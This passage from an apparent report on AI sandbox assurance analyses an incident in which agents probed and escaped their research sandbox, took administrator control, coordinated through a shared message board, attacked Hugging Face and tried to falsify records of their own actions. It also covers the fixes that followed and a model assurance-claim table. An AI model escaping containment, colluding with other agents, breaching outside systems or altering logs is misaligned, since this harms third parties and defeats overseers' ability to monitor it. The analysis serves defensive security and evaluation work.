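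The restart on July 7 is the clearest case of a missing retest. OpenAI had removed a shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable part of the server and restricted the requests that agents could make. These fixes dealt with the flaw it knew about. The rebuilt server came online early on July 6, and agents reached an outside website about 47 hours later. If the same models had spent a few days attacking the rebuilt server in an environment with no route to the internet, they might well have exposed the second flaw first.

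The cleanup after an escape also needs testing. On July 19, a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used it to regain administrator control. A test that started from a fresh copy of the server would have missed those leftovers.

### Assumptions that failed

OpenAI's figures also show why a test on ordinary tasks might have missed the problem. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. The calculations in earlier sections assume that tests have the same mix of tasks as real use, so testers who left out the unsolved tasks would have badly underestimated how often agents look for a way out.

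OpenAI also found that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. Some agents were allowed to work far longer than the company's products permit, so short test runs would probably have understated the risk.

The runs weren't independent either. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the incident at OpenAI's invitation.

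Only a few percent of the agents joined in, so a small test could easily miss this behavior. If it occurs in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 independent test runs will show it.

The formulas also hold only if testers detect every escape. Agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says it saw attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. An operator should still use records the agent can't alter, such as network logs kept on another machine, to judge whether an escape happened.

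### How far OpenAI's changes answer the failure

On July 20, OpenAI blocked the environment's access to the package server, and it later removed the server from the environment. It also moved every run there into a microVM, which at first had no outbound network access. High-risk work now has two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of machines. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services.

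MicroVMs address the smaller part of the failure. They make it harder for an agent to get from its sandbox to the host, but a microVM with access to the package server would still have let through the requests that got OpenAI's agents onto the internet. Removing that service closed the route, and the second network layer should help if another service has a flaw.

OpenAI expects that an agent facing several independent controls would have to get past all of them at once. On July 9, an agent got past them in stages. It took control of its virtual machine, ran into the network controls, and then found a way around those. Extra layers add much less protection against an agent that keeps its gains from one stage to the next.

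Continuous testing is the change that most directly keeps an assurance claim from going out of date. OpenAI wants its own models to keep attacking its research environments to find flaws in software, services and configuration. When it published the plan in August, the tools were still in development and existing security teams were doing the first assessments. The plan gives no number of attempts, so outsiders can't compare the testing with what the agents could do.

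The new rule for alarms may make more difference in the short term. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run on June 27, when staff knew the alert was real. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew the details of the incident it was testing against. As Kahn reported, the company paused training again in September because its upgrades had proved insufficient.

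### Misconfiguration or persistence

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) calls the episode an operational security failure. OpenAI had placed its agents in separate containers but given them all access to a shared service that could reach the internet. Many agents also used the same login. Anyone with that login could write files for others to read, so the agents could exchange messages without exploiting a flaw.

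Jason Keirstead, an executive at the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to such a server was "entirely unnecessary". Kyle Ryan of the startup Pensar made a similar criticism of Hugging Face's defenses, calling the break-in "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense" in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

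Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that companies had tested models this way for years and that the change was in the models' capability. The agents were also persistent. The Next Web reports 17,600 actions against Hugging Face over four and a half days, or about one every 22 seconds, and most failed. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures make it less likely that one badly designed server explains all the incidents, although the three companies could have made similar mistakes.

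The agents also found at least three previously unknown flaws in the package server between June 26 and July 13. Even a perfectly configured copy of the server would have had the same flaws. A team that made a few hundred attempts might not have found any, and the bad design could then have gone unnoticed for longer.

The agents had a way out because of a misconfiguration, and they found it within weeks because they kept trying. An operator should fix the configuration first, because removing an unnecessary service takes little effort and protects against any number of attempts through it. If the agent needs the service, the operator has to test it for the full attempt budget.

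### A model claim

The claim below is for the coding agent in the invented example. It counts whole runs, so it covers anything the agent does within a run. A 10% chance of escape may be tolerable if the host holds nothing valuable and can't reach anything that does. Supporting a claim of 1% instead would take about 6.5 million clean runs.

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The virtual machine, shared folder, package mirror and code-server token, in the versions and settings on the attached list. An escape is any event in which the agent reads, changes or reaches something outside them without permission |
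| Attempt unit | One run of up to two hours and 2.5 million tokens, from a clean sandbox, with no information from other runs |
| Attempt budget | 21,600 runs over 90 days, across all 20 copies |
| Tolerated risk | At most a 10% chance of one or more escapes, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | 650,000 independent runs by the same model, with the same limits and tools and instructions to escape. Marker files and network logs outside the sandbox showed no escape. Both had detected every escape that testers staged beforehand |
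| Expiry conditions | The claim ends after 90 days or 21,600 runs, whichever comes first. It ends earlier if any listed version or setting changes, if someone publishes a flaw in a listed component, if the model, its tools or its run limits change, if copies gain a way to share information, or if staff can't explain an alarm within 30 minutes. A named person stops the agent when any of these happens |
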